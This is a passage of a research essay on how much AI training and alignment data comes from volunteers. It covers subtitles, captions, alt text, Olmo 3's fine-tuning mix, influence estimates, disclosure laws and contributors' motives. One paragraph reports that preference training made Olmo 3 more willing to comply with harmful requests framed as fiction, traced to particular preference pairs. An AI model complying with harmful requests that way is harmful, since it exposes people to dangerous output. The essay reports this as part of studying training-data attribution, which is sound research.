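Two studies from 2026 confirm the wider fault, though their rates cover all invented text, not just the Amara credit. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports rates between 21% and 76% with Whisper's own silence filter switched on, depending on the collection of sounds. The results vary this much partly because researchers use different settings and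 count different things. For example, every clip in Zolkepli's test produced some output if a lone full stop counts.

Zolkepli also reduces the problem through further training, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala do so by altering the model's internal activity as it writes. Barański and colleagues delete phrases that the model often invents, including the Amara credit, from the finished transcript. Developers have good reason to remove that credit, but it is one of the few places where an AI model's output names the people whose work the model learned from.

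### The end of YouTube's community captions

YouTube viewers used to be able to write captions and translations for other people's videos, and the channel's owner could publish them. YouTube removed the feature on September 28, 2020, saying it "was rarely used and had problems with spam/abuse", in a statement quoted by The Limping Chicken (2020), a deaf news site. A petition with 500,000 signatures didn't change the decision, as Corrigan (2020) reported in *YouTube crowdsourced captions feature to go despite 500K signature petition*.

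YouTube's two reasons, abuse and low use, both had some basis. A YouTuber had shown in 2019 that people were inserting abusive comments into captions on popular videos. But the journalist Liam O'Dell, cited by techyes, said many deaf creators thought YouTube had promoted the feature poorly and then made it harder to use by requiring owners to approve each contribution. If they were right, YouTube was partly responsible for the low use.

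Deaf viewers lost captions on channels whose owners wouldn't write them, and people who watched in a second language lost translations. Disabled creators also lost help. The deaf YouTuber Rikki Poynter told YouTube that some of them could neither caption their own videos nor afford to pay someone else to do it, according to The Mighty's *YouTube Will Discontinue Community Captions Feature in September* (2020). Cripple Media reported that existing captions stayed online and that YouTube offered six months of Amara as a substitute.

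Speech datasets suggest that human-made subtitles have since become rarer on YouTube. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of videos with both human and automatic subtitles. People made the subtitles for 20% of the data in the second version of that collection, but for only 3.7% in the third. Chen and colleagues suspect that automatic subtitles have become good enough that fewer people bother to make their own. The end of community captions may also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. Some of the drop may also come from the choice of videos, because the third version favors recent uploads, includes many very short videos and spreads its searches more evenly across languages.

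Better automatic subtitles also make human ones less necessary for training. Chen and colleagues trained speech models in seven languages, and in six of them the best model used all the transcripts, without filtering by quality.

### Withholding alt text

A blogger at vale.rocks, who asks people to add alt text to the images they post, reported in April 2026 that some now refuse because it "helps companies train AI". Nobody knows how common this is. The blogger objects that leaving out alt text harms disabled readers while doing almost nothing to AI companies.

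The refusal has some logic. An image without alt text can't enter a dataset built the way LAION-5B was, so an artist who omits it keeps the picture from training an image generator by that route. But one missing image among billions makes no measurable difference to the model, and a developer who wants the picture can have another model describe it. A blind reader could also ask an AI tool for a description, but HTML5 Accessibility's *alt left* (2024) explains that a screen reader may skip an image without one, so its user doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

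Other people are adding alt text partly for AI systems. Brown University's *How AI is Impacting Our Websites, Improve your Alt Text* (2025) tells the university's web editors that good descriptions matter for both human readers and AI crawlers. Blind readers benefit either way, but these mixed motives will make altruistic alt text even harder for researchers to count.

### Machine-written captions and what they miss

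Developers increasingly replace people's captions with synthetic ones. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* gives LAION images new captions with a fixed structure, and image generators trained on them follow prompts more closely. A synthetic caption can describe the visible scene more fully than the old alt text, but it can't recover what only the person who posted the picture knew, such as who is in it or why it mattered.

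Websites are making the same replacement for their readers. Facebook's system once described a photograph of President Kennedy in his car, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Hanley and colleagues report that the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". In an example from Edwards, software described two BuzzFeed pictures of "disrespectful" sandwiches as a close-up of a sandwich, while a person mentioned the tiny piece of ham, the tiny egg and the single scrap of cheese. Current models would probably list the ingredients, but without the accompanying post they might not identify the small portions as the joke.

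*Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an essay from the American Foundation for the Blind, argues that describing a graph to a researcher takes different language and detail from describing a meme to someone scrolling through Instagram, and that AI models can't identify which details are relevant. It accepts that a vague description is better than none, but recommends that people write the final text with suggestions from AI, and that platforms label machine-written descriptions.

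Blind people do find AI descriptions useful. For *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2026), Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who already used such tools. About three quarters used AI at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries, and more than half would use only AI when privacy mattered most. Half also asked a sighted person for help through a remote service at least weekly. The most common error they met was a missing detail, such as a brand name or an ingredient.

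Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clear photos but 75% in photos that were blurred, rotated or badly framed, and 69% in photos with several of these faults. Newer models outperform all four, so accuracy is probably higher now. But blind people often can't tell that a photo is blurred or that the label is out of frame, and the survey's respondents said taking a good picture was still the hardest part.

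## How much of alignment data is volunteer work

The share of alignment data that volunteers supply depends on how researchers measure it. They can count datasets or training examples, estimate how much each document influenced a model's answers, or calculate what it would cost to pay people for the same work. The results differ so much that a person could honestly argue for "almost none" or "more than half".

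### Counting datasets

The broadest count is in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which traced the sources of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections popular that year. Wikipedia was a source for about 15% of the datasets, Reddit for 6.2%, wikiHow for 2.7%, Stack Exchange for 2.0% and Quora for 1.6%. Together the five sites contributed to at most 27% of the datasets, and to fewer if some datasets drew on more than one site.

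These percentages show where text came from, which isn't always who did the work. A set of quiz questions about Wikipedia articles counts toward Wikipedia's 15% even if paid annotators wrote every question and answer. In addition, most of the text from Wikipedia is factual prose, which shows a model little about how to treat the person asking.

Each dataset also counts once, whatever its size. Five collections account for 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, largely because they divide their material finely by task or language. Another collection holds 10.6 million examples from Stack Exchange but counts as one dataset.

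Counting examples instead of datasets can reverse the result. Reddit was a source for only one of the sixteen datasets, but the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes holds 349,000 of the about 660,000 examples in the five collections of ranked responses. Volunteers therefore supplied more than half (53%) of the ranked examples in these popular open collections.

The count is also three years old. The figures from Mahari and colleagues imply that about a fifth of the datasets were already synthetic in 2023, and developers now rely on synthetic data much more heavily.

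### Counting examples

We can make a more recent count for Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues list the source of all 2,152,112 prompts used to fine-tune its Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning. The table sorts the prompts by direct source, meaning the kind of dataset the developers took them from.

| Direct source | Components | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer projects | Aya (99,987) and OpenAssistant (7,132) | 107,119 | 5.0% |
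| Chat logs | WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT | 302,406 | 14.1% |
| Older research datasets, some with paid labels | FLAN (89,981) and SciRIFF (4,557) | 94,538 | 4.4% |
| Mostly written by AI models or generated by software | Everything else | 1,648,049 | 76.6% |

Counted by direct source, volunteers contributed 5.0% of the data (107,119 of 2,152,112). This share is small, but probably at least as large as that of paid annotators, whose work appears mainly in the older research datasets. A commercial developer with a large annotation budget would probably have a very different balance.

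The chat logs are a borderline case. Real people wrote the prompts, but mostly to get help for themselves, so their messages fit the definition of prosocial labor poorly. Including them would raise the share to 19%.

Following the material back to its ultimate source, the people who first wrote it, can move the figure in either direction. It falls if corrected examples don't count, because volunteers wrote only 139,000 of Aya's 204,000 examples from scratch. If the Aya examples in this mix are typical, that leaves:

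7,132 + (99,987 × 139,000 / 204,000) ≈ 75,260 examples, or 3.5%

It rises because volunteers also wrote some of the material behind other components. FLAN repackages hundreds of older datasets, and some of those use Wikipedia or forum text. The mix also includes 99,268 science questions from the OpenThoughts project and 186,345 programming prompts, and the list doesn't show who first wrote either. Some of the programming prompts probably come from The Algorithms, a public repository of example programs that Ettinger and colleagues used for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. A very generous count would credit all three components to volunteers:

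107,119 + 89,981 + 99,268 + 186,345 = 482,713 examples, or 22.4%

The true share is probably well below 22%, since FLAN also draws on news, reviews and other professional writing, and The Algorithms was only one of four sources for the reasoning version's Python prompts. The share could exceed 22% if indirect contributions were counted, because the AI models that wrote the synthetic examples were trained on forum posts and Wikipedia. But nearly every example would then count as partly volunteer work, so the share would no longer be very informative.

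Volunteers supplied only the prompts for some of the data. For the Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues describe replacing answers that older AI models had written, which suggests that they kept the volunteers' own answers. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, volunteers supplied 4.6% of the fine-tuning prompts but none of the answers. Their projects also supplied 2.7% of the prompts in the Instruct version's preference data, where AI models wrote both responses in every pair. Counting only human answers and human preferences would therefore miss the volunteer work in those two sets.

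### Estimating influence

Some examples matter more than others, so a count doesn't show how much a dataset contributes. The most direct way to measure that is to train a model with and without the data. Ettinger and colleagues did this on a small scale while choosing their data mix. Adding Aya prompts, with answers from an AI model, to a base of 100,000 reasoning examples raised the average score on nine tests from 39.2 to 41.9. Adding the synthetic dataset SYNTHETIC-2 raised it to 47.3. In a similar experiment for the Instruct version, Aya made almost no difference (29.0 to 29.1). The tests mostly covered mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, so much of the benefit of a multilingual collection like Aya would not have shown up in the scores.

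Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document it learned from. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would happen instead. The influence of a document x on a particular answer is approximately:

influence(x) = −∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(x)

Each ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's parameters. The last term gives the slopes of the loss on the document, and training on the document pushes the parameters the opposite way. H measures how sharply a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would damage what the model learned from that data. The first term gives the effect of each change on the probability of the answer. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

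Suppose a model has only two parameters and a document pushes them up with strengths 4 and 5. The other data resists changes to the first parameter with strength 2 and to the second with strength 10, so the parameters shift by 4/2 = 2 and 5/10 = 0.5. If the log-probability of the answer rises at a rate of 1 with the first parameter and 2 with the second, the influence is (1 × 2) + (2 × 0.5) = 3. A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H.

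In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking every pretraining document for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each and ranked them for 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model.

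Stack Exchange text was about ten times as common among the most influential documents for the mathematical questions as chance would predict, and other sources of code were about twice as common as chance would predict. For factual questions, Wikipedia and trivia were among the most influential sources. The tenfold figure is relative to Stack Exchange's share of the pretraining text, so if that share were 1%, Stack Exchange would make up about 10% of the most influential documents.

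The rest of the study suggests why Stack Exchange ranked so high. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7% of mathematical ones. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended instead to demonstrate a method. When the models calculated the slope of a line, for instance, many of these documents gave the formula or a short program for it, and the same documents tended to be influential for slope questions with different numbers. People who answer questions on Stack Exchange often write this kind of explanation, and a model apparently learns more than the particular answer from it.

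But Stack Exchange was similarly overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, which made the models' answers less likely. So the site's text had a large effect on mathematical answers, but not always a helpful one. Ruis and colleagues also sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the sample could have missed the documents most important for reasoning if those are very rare. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions.

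For alignment, the more serious limit is that they left out the fine-tuning data, where developers do most of their deliberate work on a model's behavior. Calculating a slope is also very different from giving considerate advice. A study of Olmo 3 by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech, described in the Allen Institute's (Ai2) *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, comes closer. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled about 5.7 million pretraining documents from 576 categories and estimated each category's influence on four tests. One test, SocialIQA, covers people's feelings, intentions and behavior in everyday situations.

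Olmo 3's answers on SocialIQA relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The other three tests relied more on technical documentation and science writing. When Matlin and Chakraborty made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its SocialIQA score fell further than when they did the same with random literary documents. This supports the method, but it complicates any claim for the importance of volunteer work, because literature had the strongest link to social reasoning and much of it is professional work. The threads are more likely to come from volunteers, but the unlearning experiment covered only literature.

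Researchers can now also trace behavior to fine-tuning data, at least for open models. Preference training made Olmo 3 more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as fiction. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had traced part of this change to individual preference pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. AI models wrote the responses in those pairs, so volunteers had little to do with the change.

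Influence estimates also depend on the model and the method. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied data that makes models misbehave after fine-tuning and found that the most influential examples differed from model to model. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but the study couldn't establish what made an example influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method because it supports their claim about a dataset's influence. In a negotiation over a license fee, a website would have reason to choose a method that gives its data high influence, and an AI company would have reason to choose one that gives it low influence.

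### The cost of replacing volunteers

Another approach is to estimate the cost of hiring people to do the same work. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) does this for Reddit's moderators. Reddit keeps a private log for each forum with the time of every moderation action. The researchers obtained logs from 126 forums. A bot had already made 84 of these logs public, and moderators of the other 42 forums agreed to share theirs.

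The logs record when a moderator finished an action but not when they started. If two actions by the same moderator were no more than 60 seconds apart, the researchers counted the gap as the time spent on the second one. For an isolated action, or the first in a series, they used that moderator's median time for the same type of action. The median moderator spent 10 seconds a day moderating, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the work.

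To extend the estimate to all of Reddit, they modeled how the time people spent moderating related to their public activity, such as the number of comments they posted officially as moderators. They applied this model to 21,522 active moderators and arrived at 466 hours a day in 2020. A second method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours. They took wages from 160 people offering similar services on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The median rate in the United States was $20 an hour:

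466 hours × 365 days × $20 ≈ $3.4 million a year

This was equivalent to 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The same work would have cost about $1 million at $6 an hour, the median rate for freelancers in the Philippines, and $4.4 million at $26 an hour, the American average. The choice of wage therefore affects the estimate more than the uncertainty about hours does.

Li and colleagues describe the estimate of hours as a minimum, and it is probably low. It comes to about eight hours a year for each active moderator. The logs omit messages to users, discussions among moderators and time spent building moderation bots, and the estimate excludes private forums. A freelancer would also need time to learn what a particular community considers acceptable.

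Even an accurate total wouldn't measure the value of Reddit's moderation as alignment data, because the moderators were mainly keeping forums usable and affected AI models only as a side effect. The estimate also excludes everyone who wrote or voted on the posts. Li and colleagues suggest using the same method for answers on question-and-answer sites, by measuring the hours of a sample of contributors and extending the result to the rest. They also mention that Stack Overflow sold for $1.8 billion in 2021, which suggests a very different value for what volunteers can produce, although the price also covered the software, the brand and the business.

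The cost of replacing votes depends on the price of each comparison. At an illustrative price of $1 each, the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs behind WorldPM would cost $15 million to replace, over four times the estimate for a year of Reddit moderation. If an AI model could make the comparisons well enough, the cost would be far lower. Replacement cost therefore falls as substitutes improve, even if the volunteers do the same work.

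### Why the measures disagree

Measures of a single source's contribution can differ widely, as they do for Stack Exchange. It was a source for 2.0% of the datasets in the 2023 audit, and it isn't named among the sources of Olmo 3's Instruct mix. But its text was ten times as common as expected among the documents that most affected mathematical answers in Cohere's models.

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Counting datasets shows how many projects used a source, but not how much they took from it. Counting fine-tuning examples leaves out pretraining, which is where most forum answers enter a model's training. It also leaves out the Reddit answers used to build the DataComp-LM filter. An influence estimate can include pretraining, but it applies only to the model, questions and document sample the researchers chose. Replacement cost depends as much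 on the labor market as on the data.

Influence is the most useful of the four for predicting what models would lose without volunteers, because a small amount of data can have a large effect. It is also the least certain, and researchers have measured it mainly on tasks that have little to do with helpfulness or honesty. The 5% figure for Olmo 3 is much more reliable, but it covers only the share of one model's fine-tuning prompts that came from projects volunteers built to train chatbots.

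### What commercial developers disclose

Outsiders can't make even this narrow calculation for Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini. It requires a list of the fine-tuning data with sizes and sources, and ideally the preference pairs themselves, but companies rarely release either. OpenAI and Anthropic had published three of the five ranked collections in the 2023 audit, but these came from early research projects and don't show what the companies use today. Olmo 3 is not a good guide either, because a commercial developer may buy far more human preference data, which would lower the volunteers' share, or license far more forum data, which could raise it.

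The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The official template requires developers to list large public datasets and describe private ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also name their crawlers and state the period of collection. For scraped text, they have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of data, or the top 5% for smaller companies, the business news site PYMNTS reported. If companies followed this rule, outsiders could at least check whether Reddit or Stack Exchange was on the list.

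So far they mostly haven't. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. In August, it reported that none of the developers behind the 39 summaries it had found had named the specific websites they crawled. Many named Common Crawl as a source without saying which version, so nobody could look up the pages. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's summary had no information about scraped domains, even though Reddit had sued the company in 2025 over the alleged scraping of users' comments.

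The number of summaries has since doubled, but those from leading companies still get poor grades. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that AIAL believes should have one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. The best grades went to small or public-minded developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers all later releases of the model, even though a company could change the fine-tuning data between releases.

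Full compliance wouldn't reveal the volunteers' share either. Developers report the amount of text only in wide bands, which *EU AI Act Training Transparency* (Maynard) reduces to three ranks to compare companies. A list of domains could show that a company had scraped a forum, but not whether it used the posts for pretraining, for preference pairs or as examples for a quality filter.

California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. Tyler Johnston explains on the blog Model Republic that companies must describe the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston complains that a chatbot appeared to have written Anthropic's entire disclosure and that AI companies aren't taking the law seriously. An AI-written disclosure could still be accurate, so how specific it is matters more than who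 wrote it.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups training data into public data, data from partners, information from users or from human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* uses similarly broad categories, including datasets that other organizations have gathered and made openly available. Neither document has a separate category for volunteer work. A forum answer could count as public data if the company scraped it, or as partner data if the company licensed it. Either way, it would be grouped with other material obtained the same way, such as news articles and product pages.

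## Why people contribute, and how AI changes their reasons

Volunteers will keep supplying alignment data only while they have reasons to contribute. Most of those reasons have nothing to do with AI, but AI affects how many people read a volunteer's work, whether anyone thanks them for it, and how long it takes to write.

### A model of one contribution

A simple inequality can describe the decision. A person contributes when

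W + (b × N) + R + C > E

Here W is warm glow, the satisfaction of having given something. N is the number of readers the person expects to help, and b is how much she values helping one of them. R is the value of recognition, such as upvotes, thanks or a reputation score, and C is the value to her career. E is the effort of writing. Values and effort are measured in minutes, so a warm glow of 10 means that she would spend 10 minutes for that feeling alone.

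The table applies this to the nurse who explained shivering on Reddit. The numbers are invented, including the value she places on helping one reader, which is 0.05 minutes (three seconds) of her time.

| Term | 2016 | AI answers most readers | AI also helps her write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow (W) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Readers helped (b × N) | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 5 |
| Recognition (R) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
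| Career (C) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | 35 | 17 | 17 |
| Effort (E) | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Does she write? | Yes | No | Yes |

If three quarters of her readers ask a chatbot instead, writing the answer is no longer worth her time unless a chatbot also drafts it for her. But she might take less satisfaction in a text she only edited. If her warm glow fell from 10 to 4, the total would be 11 and she would stop.

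Career value matters more to a programmer who answers questions before a job search. Suppose warm glow is worth 5 minutes to this person, readers 10, recognition 5 and career prospects 15. The total is 35 again, and the effort is 25 minutes. Once the programmer has a job, the total drops to 20, which is less than the effort, so the programmer stops answering even if AI has changed nothing.

People don't do this arithmetic, and the terms aren't independent. For example, a larger audience usually brings more upvotes, and a reward can weaken warm glow. The model is still useful for sorting the evidence because most studies of volunteers concern one or two of its terms.

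### Warm glow

The idea of warm glow comes from the economist James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). People may donate out of altruism, but they may also do so out of social pressure, guilt or sympathy, or simply because they enjoy giving.

A forum answer is a public good, meaning that anyone can use it without leaving less for others. A pure altruist cares that the answer exists but not who wrote it, and so is content to let someone else write it. In a large enough group, there is nearly always someone else, so the share of people who contribute should shrink to zero as the group grows. Andreoni pointed out in 1993 that this poorly describes organizations such as the American Red Cross, and it doesn't fit Wikipedia either. Economists therefore needed a motive like valuing the act of giving. If people have that motive, another person's gift doesn't fully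 replace their own.

Andreoni's distinction between wanting people to be helped and enjoying helping them matters more now that a chatbot can provide the help. A pure altruist has no reason to explain shivering once a chatbot explains it equally well, because readers get the help anyway, but someone who enjoys explaining may carry on. However, Andreoni was writing about charitable donations, and it isn't clear that the enjoyment would last if nobody seemed to need the explanation.

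### A smaller audience

Zhang and Zhu (2011) found, in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, that when the authorities in mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, editors elsewhere cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. These editors could still use the site but had lost many of their readers and collaborators. If they had been editing mainly because somebody had to, they should have done more to make up for the missing editors.

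Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to social benefits, which grow with the size of the group and with how much a person contributes. Zhu described two such benefits in CBS News' *How Chinese Wikipedia Proved that Benefits, Not Size, Matter*. Contributors may enjoy dealing with one another, and a broader audience may make their work feel more meaningful. Social contact seems to have mattered a good deal. *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, Reagle's short summary of the study, reports that decreases were larger for contributors who had a user or talk page on the site and for those who had collaborators behind the block.

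The block removed readers and fellow editors at once, while chatbots mostly draw away readers first and the remaining editors can still find each other, so the 42.8% is not a forecast of AI's effect. Even an editor who cares only about helping readers has less reason to write when there are fewer of them, so the result is not evidence of selfishness either.

### Careers and recognition

Stack Overflow gives its users reputation points, which employers can see. To test whether people contribute to help their careers, Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, compared activity on the site before and after users found a new job. They separated activity that raises reputation from activity that doesn't, because any loss of free time from a new job should reduce both about equally.

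After Stack Overflow users changed jobs, their reputation-earning activity fell by 23.7%, while their other activity fell by 7.4%. The gap of about 16 percentage points is a rough measure of how much of the reputation-earning work they had done to get hired. It could be too low, since some people may still have been contributing with their next job in mind. It could be too high for Stack Overflow as a whole, because people who have just changed jobs probably cared more about their prospects than most users. About three quarters of the reputation-earning activity continued after the career reward became less urgent.

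Recognition can also matter to people who aren't seeking a job. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the last months before ChatGPT. The researchers gave newly posted Stack Overflow questions zero, one or two anonymous upvotes and followed the 22,856 people who had asked them. The users didn't know about the experiment and couldn't tell these votes from real ones. One upvote was worth 10 reputation points, a large gain for the median participant, who had 15.

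| Within four weeks | No added upvote | One or two added upvotes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

A second upvote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking questions had almost disappeared, but people who had received upvotes were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question.

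The increase in answering is the more interesting result, because a person whose problem is solved gains little by solving someone else's. Wachs and colleagues traced part of it to an indirect effect of upvotes, which move a question up the site's rankings so that more people see it and may answer. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by about 8 percentage points. The researchers estimate that this indirect effect could account for up to 65% of the increase in answering and up to 20% of the increase in asking. Upvotes had no detectable effect on people whose questions already had an answer.

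Receiving help may make people want to repay it by helping others, make them feel that they belong to the community, or get them used to visiting the site. The effect persisted, which fits belonging and habit better than brief gratitude, but the experiment can't separate the three explanations.

One weakness is that the researchers lost about a third of the questions they had selected, mainly because they were deleted, and lost somewhat more of those without added votes. Wachs and colleagues describe their results as robust to this. But under their own worst-case assumptions, the separate increases in asking and answering could disappear when they pool everyone who received votes. The increases remain when they count only people who received a single upvote.

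More visible recognition seems to work better. Wachs and colleagues cite experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards increased editor retention by roughly 20%, and tokens of appreciation from other editors increased productivity by 60%.

### How much of the work is altruistic

None of these studies measures altruism, but together they suggest that people don't contribute mainly to find work or only to meet a need. People keep up most of their Stack Overflow activity after they are hired. Chinese Wikipedia's remaining editors did not work harder to meet the greater need, and receiving an anonymous upvote makes people more likely to help a stranger.

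Most answers on these sites are probably prosocial labor, which allows for mixed motives, but very few would count as pure altruism, meaning help given without any satisfaction, company or credit in return. The career study doesn't show that 84% of the work is altruistic, because habit, curiosity and the pleasure of showing off also contributed to the activity that continued after people found jobs.

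The future supply of data depends more on whether contributors' motives require other people to be present than on how noble those motives are. The satisfaction of helping, or "warm glow", might last for a while after other people leave, but contributors can't get thanks, company or reputation without them.

### The paradox of reuse

In 2015 the researcher Dario Taraborelli described what he called the "paradox of reuse". As Wachs and colleagues summarize it, the more useful a community's content becomes to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the community. Search engines were already displaying volunteers' work then. Chatbots go further because they give a complete answer, and readers usually don't need to open the page it came from.

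The loss compounds, because a site that loses askers to a chatbot also loses some of its future answerers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why fevers cause shivering and gets an explanation the chatbot learned partly from the nurse's post. The student never sees the post, so the nurse gets no upvote or follow-up question. The student also never joins the forum, and the upvote experiment suggests that being helped by a person is one of the ways people start helping others.

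The nurse is quite possibly helping more people than ever, since her explanation may slightly influence the replies that millions of chatbot users read. But N in the inequality is the number of readers she expects to help, and she can't know about these users. A chatbot that told her how often her answer had been useful might restore some of her motivation, but current training methods don't preserve the link between an answer and its author.

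The paradox should be weaker where people come for the community as well as for answers. Wachs and colleagues cite research that found activity fell sharply on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming forums, which have stronger social ties.

### Crowding out

Recognition tends to strengthen people's own motives, but money can weaken them, an effect economists and psychologists call crowding out. Santy and colleagues describe a classic 1973 experiment in which preschool children who already liked drawing either expected a reward for it, received one as a surprise or received nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made earlier, when they expected a reward, were also slightly worse.

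Psychologists have offered two explanations for why rewards can weaken motivation. People may infer their motives from their own behavior, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason for drawing. Or a reward may make a free choice feel like an obligation. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole add that people do good deeds partly for the esteem they earn, and a payment makes onlookers, and perhaps the person too, unsure whether the deed was generous or done for money.

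A payment adds a term to the left side of the inequality but can reduce W and R. Suppose a forum offers the nurse a payment worth 5 minutes of her time, and her warm glow falls from 10 minutes to 2 because answering now feels like a badly paid job. The left side falls by 3 minutes, so she has less reason to write than before.

Santy and colleagues argue that this happens on paid annotation platforms. As workers lose interest, the platforms raise pay and tighten control. Workers then look for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do the task. Their position paper applies existing psychology to AI data without testing it. They accept that small incentives can help people get started.

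AI training is unusual because the volunteer typically receives nothing while someone else makes the money. The esteem explanation doesn't obviously apply, since nobody will suspect an unpaid contributor of greed. Loss of choice fits better, because people who answered strangers' questions for free may feel differently about it after learning that a company used their answers for a commercial product without asking. The experiment with children can't show whether that feeling is strong enough to stop anyone from contributing, but a photography website has provided a direct test.

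### What photographers did when their pictures became training data

Unsplash is a stock photography site with about 6 million images, which photographers let others use for free. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 of these images for training AI, including commercial systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) examines how the photographers reacted.

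Researchers compared 8,298 Unsplash photographers who had pictures in the dataset with 3,754 who did not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, so the second group shows roughly what the first would have done if Unsplash had not included their pictures. Among photographers who stayed on the site, those with pictures in the dataset then uploaded about 40% fewer new images a month than the comparison group. They were only about 1 percentage point more likely to close their accounts. The loss therefore came mainly from people who stayed but contributed less, which a site would miss if it counted only its members.

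The response is large given how little of each person's work was used. A dataset of 25,000 images from at least 8,298 people contains, on average, at most about three images per person.

Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* (2026), a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, gives further results that help explain the decline:

- Professionals reacted more strongly than casual photographers, and so did people with more pictures in the dataset.
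- The drop became larger after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available.
- Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps its images out of AI training.
- Their activity on Instagram didn't change significantly, so they had neither moved their new work there nor lost interest in sharing photographs generally.

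The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. A developer returning for more pictures would find a smaller and slightly less varied collection.

Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. In the model's terms, their audience had not shrunk in the summer of 2020, and writing tools can't have changed the effort of taking a picture. That leaves warm glow and career value as possible explanations. The reactions of professionals, the move to a paid service and the larger drop after 2022 all suggest that career value was important, because photographers had begun to see their pictures as something they could sell or as material for a competitor. Some of the early decline may instead reflect resentment that their gifts were used in a way they hadn't intended, but we can't tell from the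 study how much.

The result for photographers applies only partly to people who answer questions. Professional photographers earn money from the kind of work image generators produce, but the nurse doesn't sell explanations of fever, so her C is zero and AI training can't reduce it. Photographers could also find out that their own pictures were in a particular dataset. Forum users usually can't find out whether their posts were in a web crawl, and they are unlikely to react to something they don't know about. Programmers are more like photographers in both respects than nurses are, because AI competes with them for work and their sites have publicly sold data to AI companies. The 40% drop is therefore evidence that commercial training can discourage contributors, but it would be a poor estimate for Reddit or Wikipedia.

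### Cheaper answers

AI also makes contributing easier, and a study of Stack Overflow suggests that some people responded by answering more. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. The researchers selected users who posted at least ten times in the first year, and called them consumers if at least 80% of their posts were questions and producers if at least 80% were answers.

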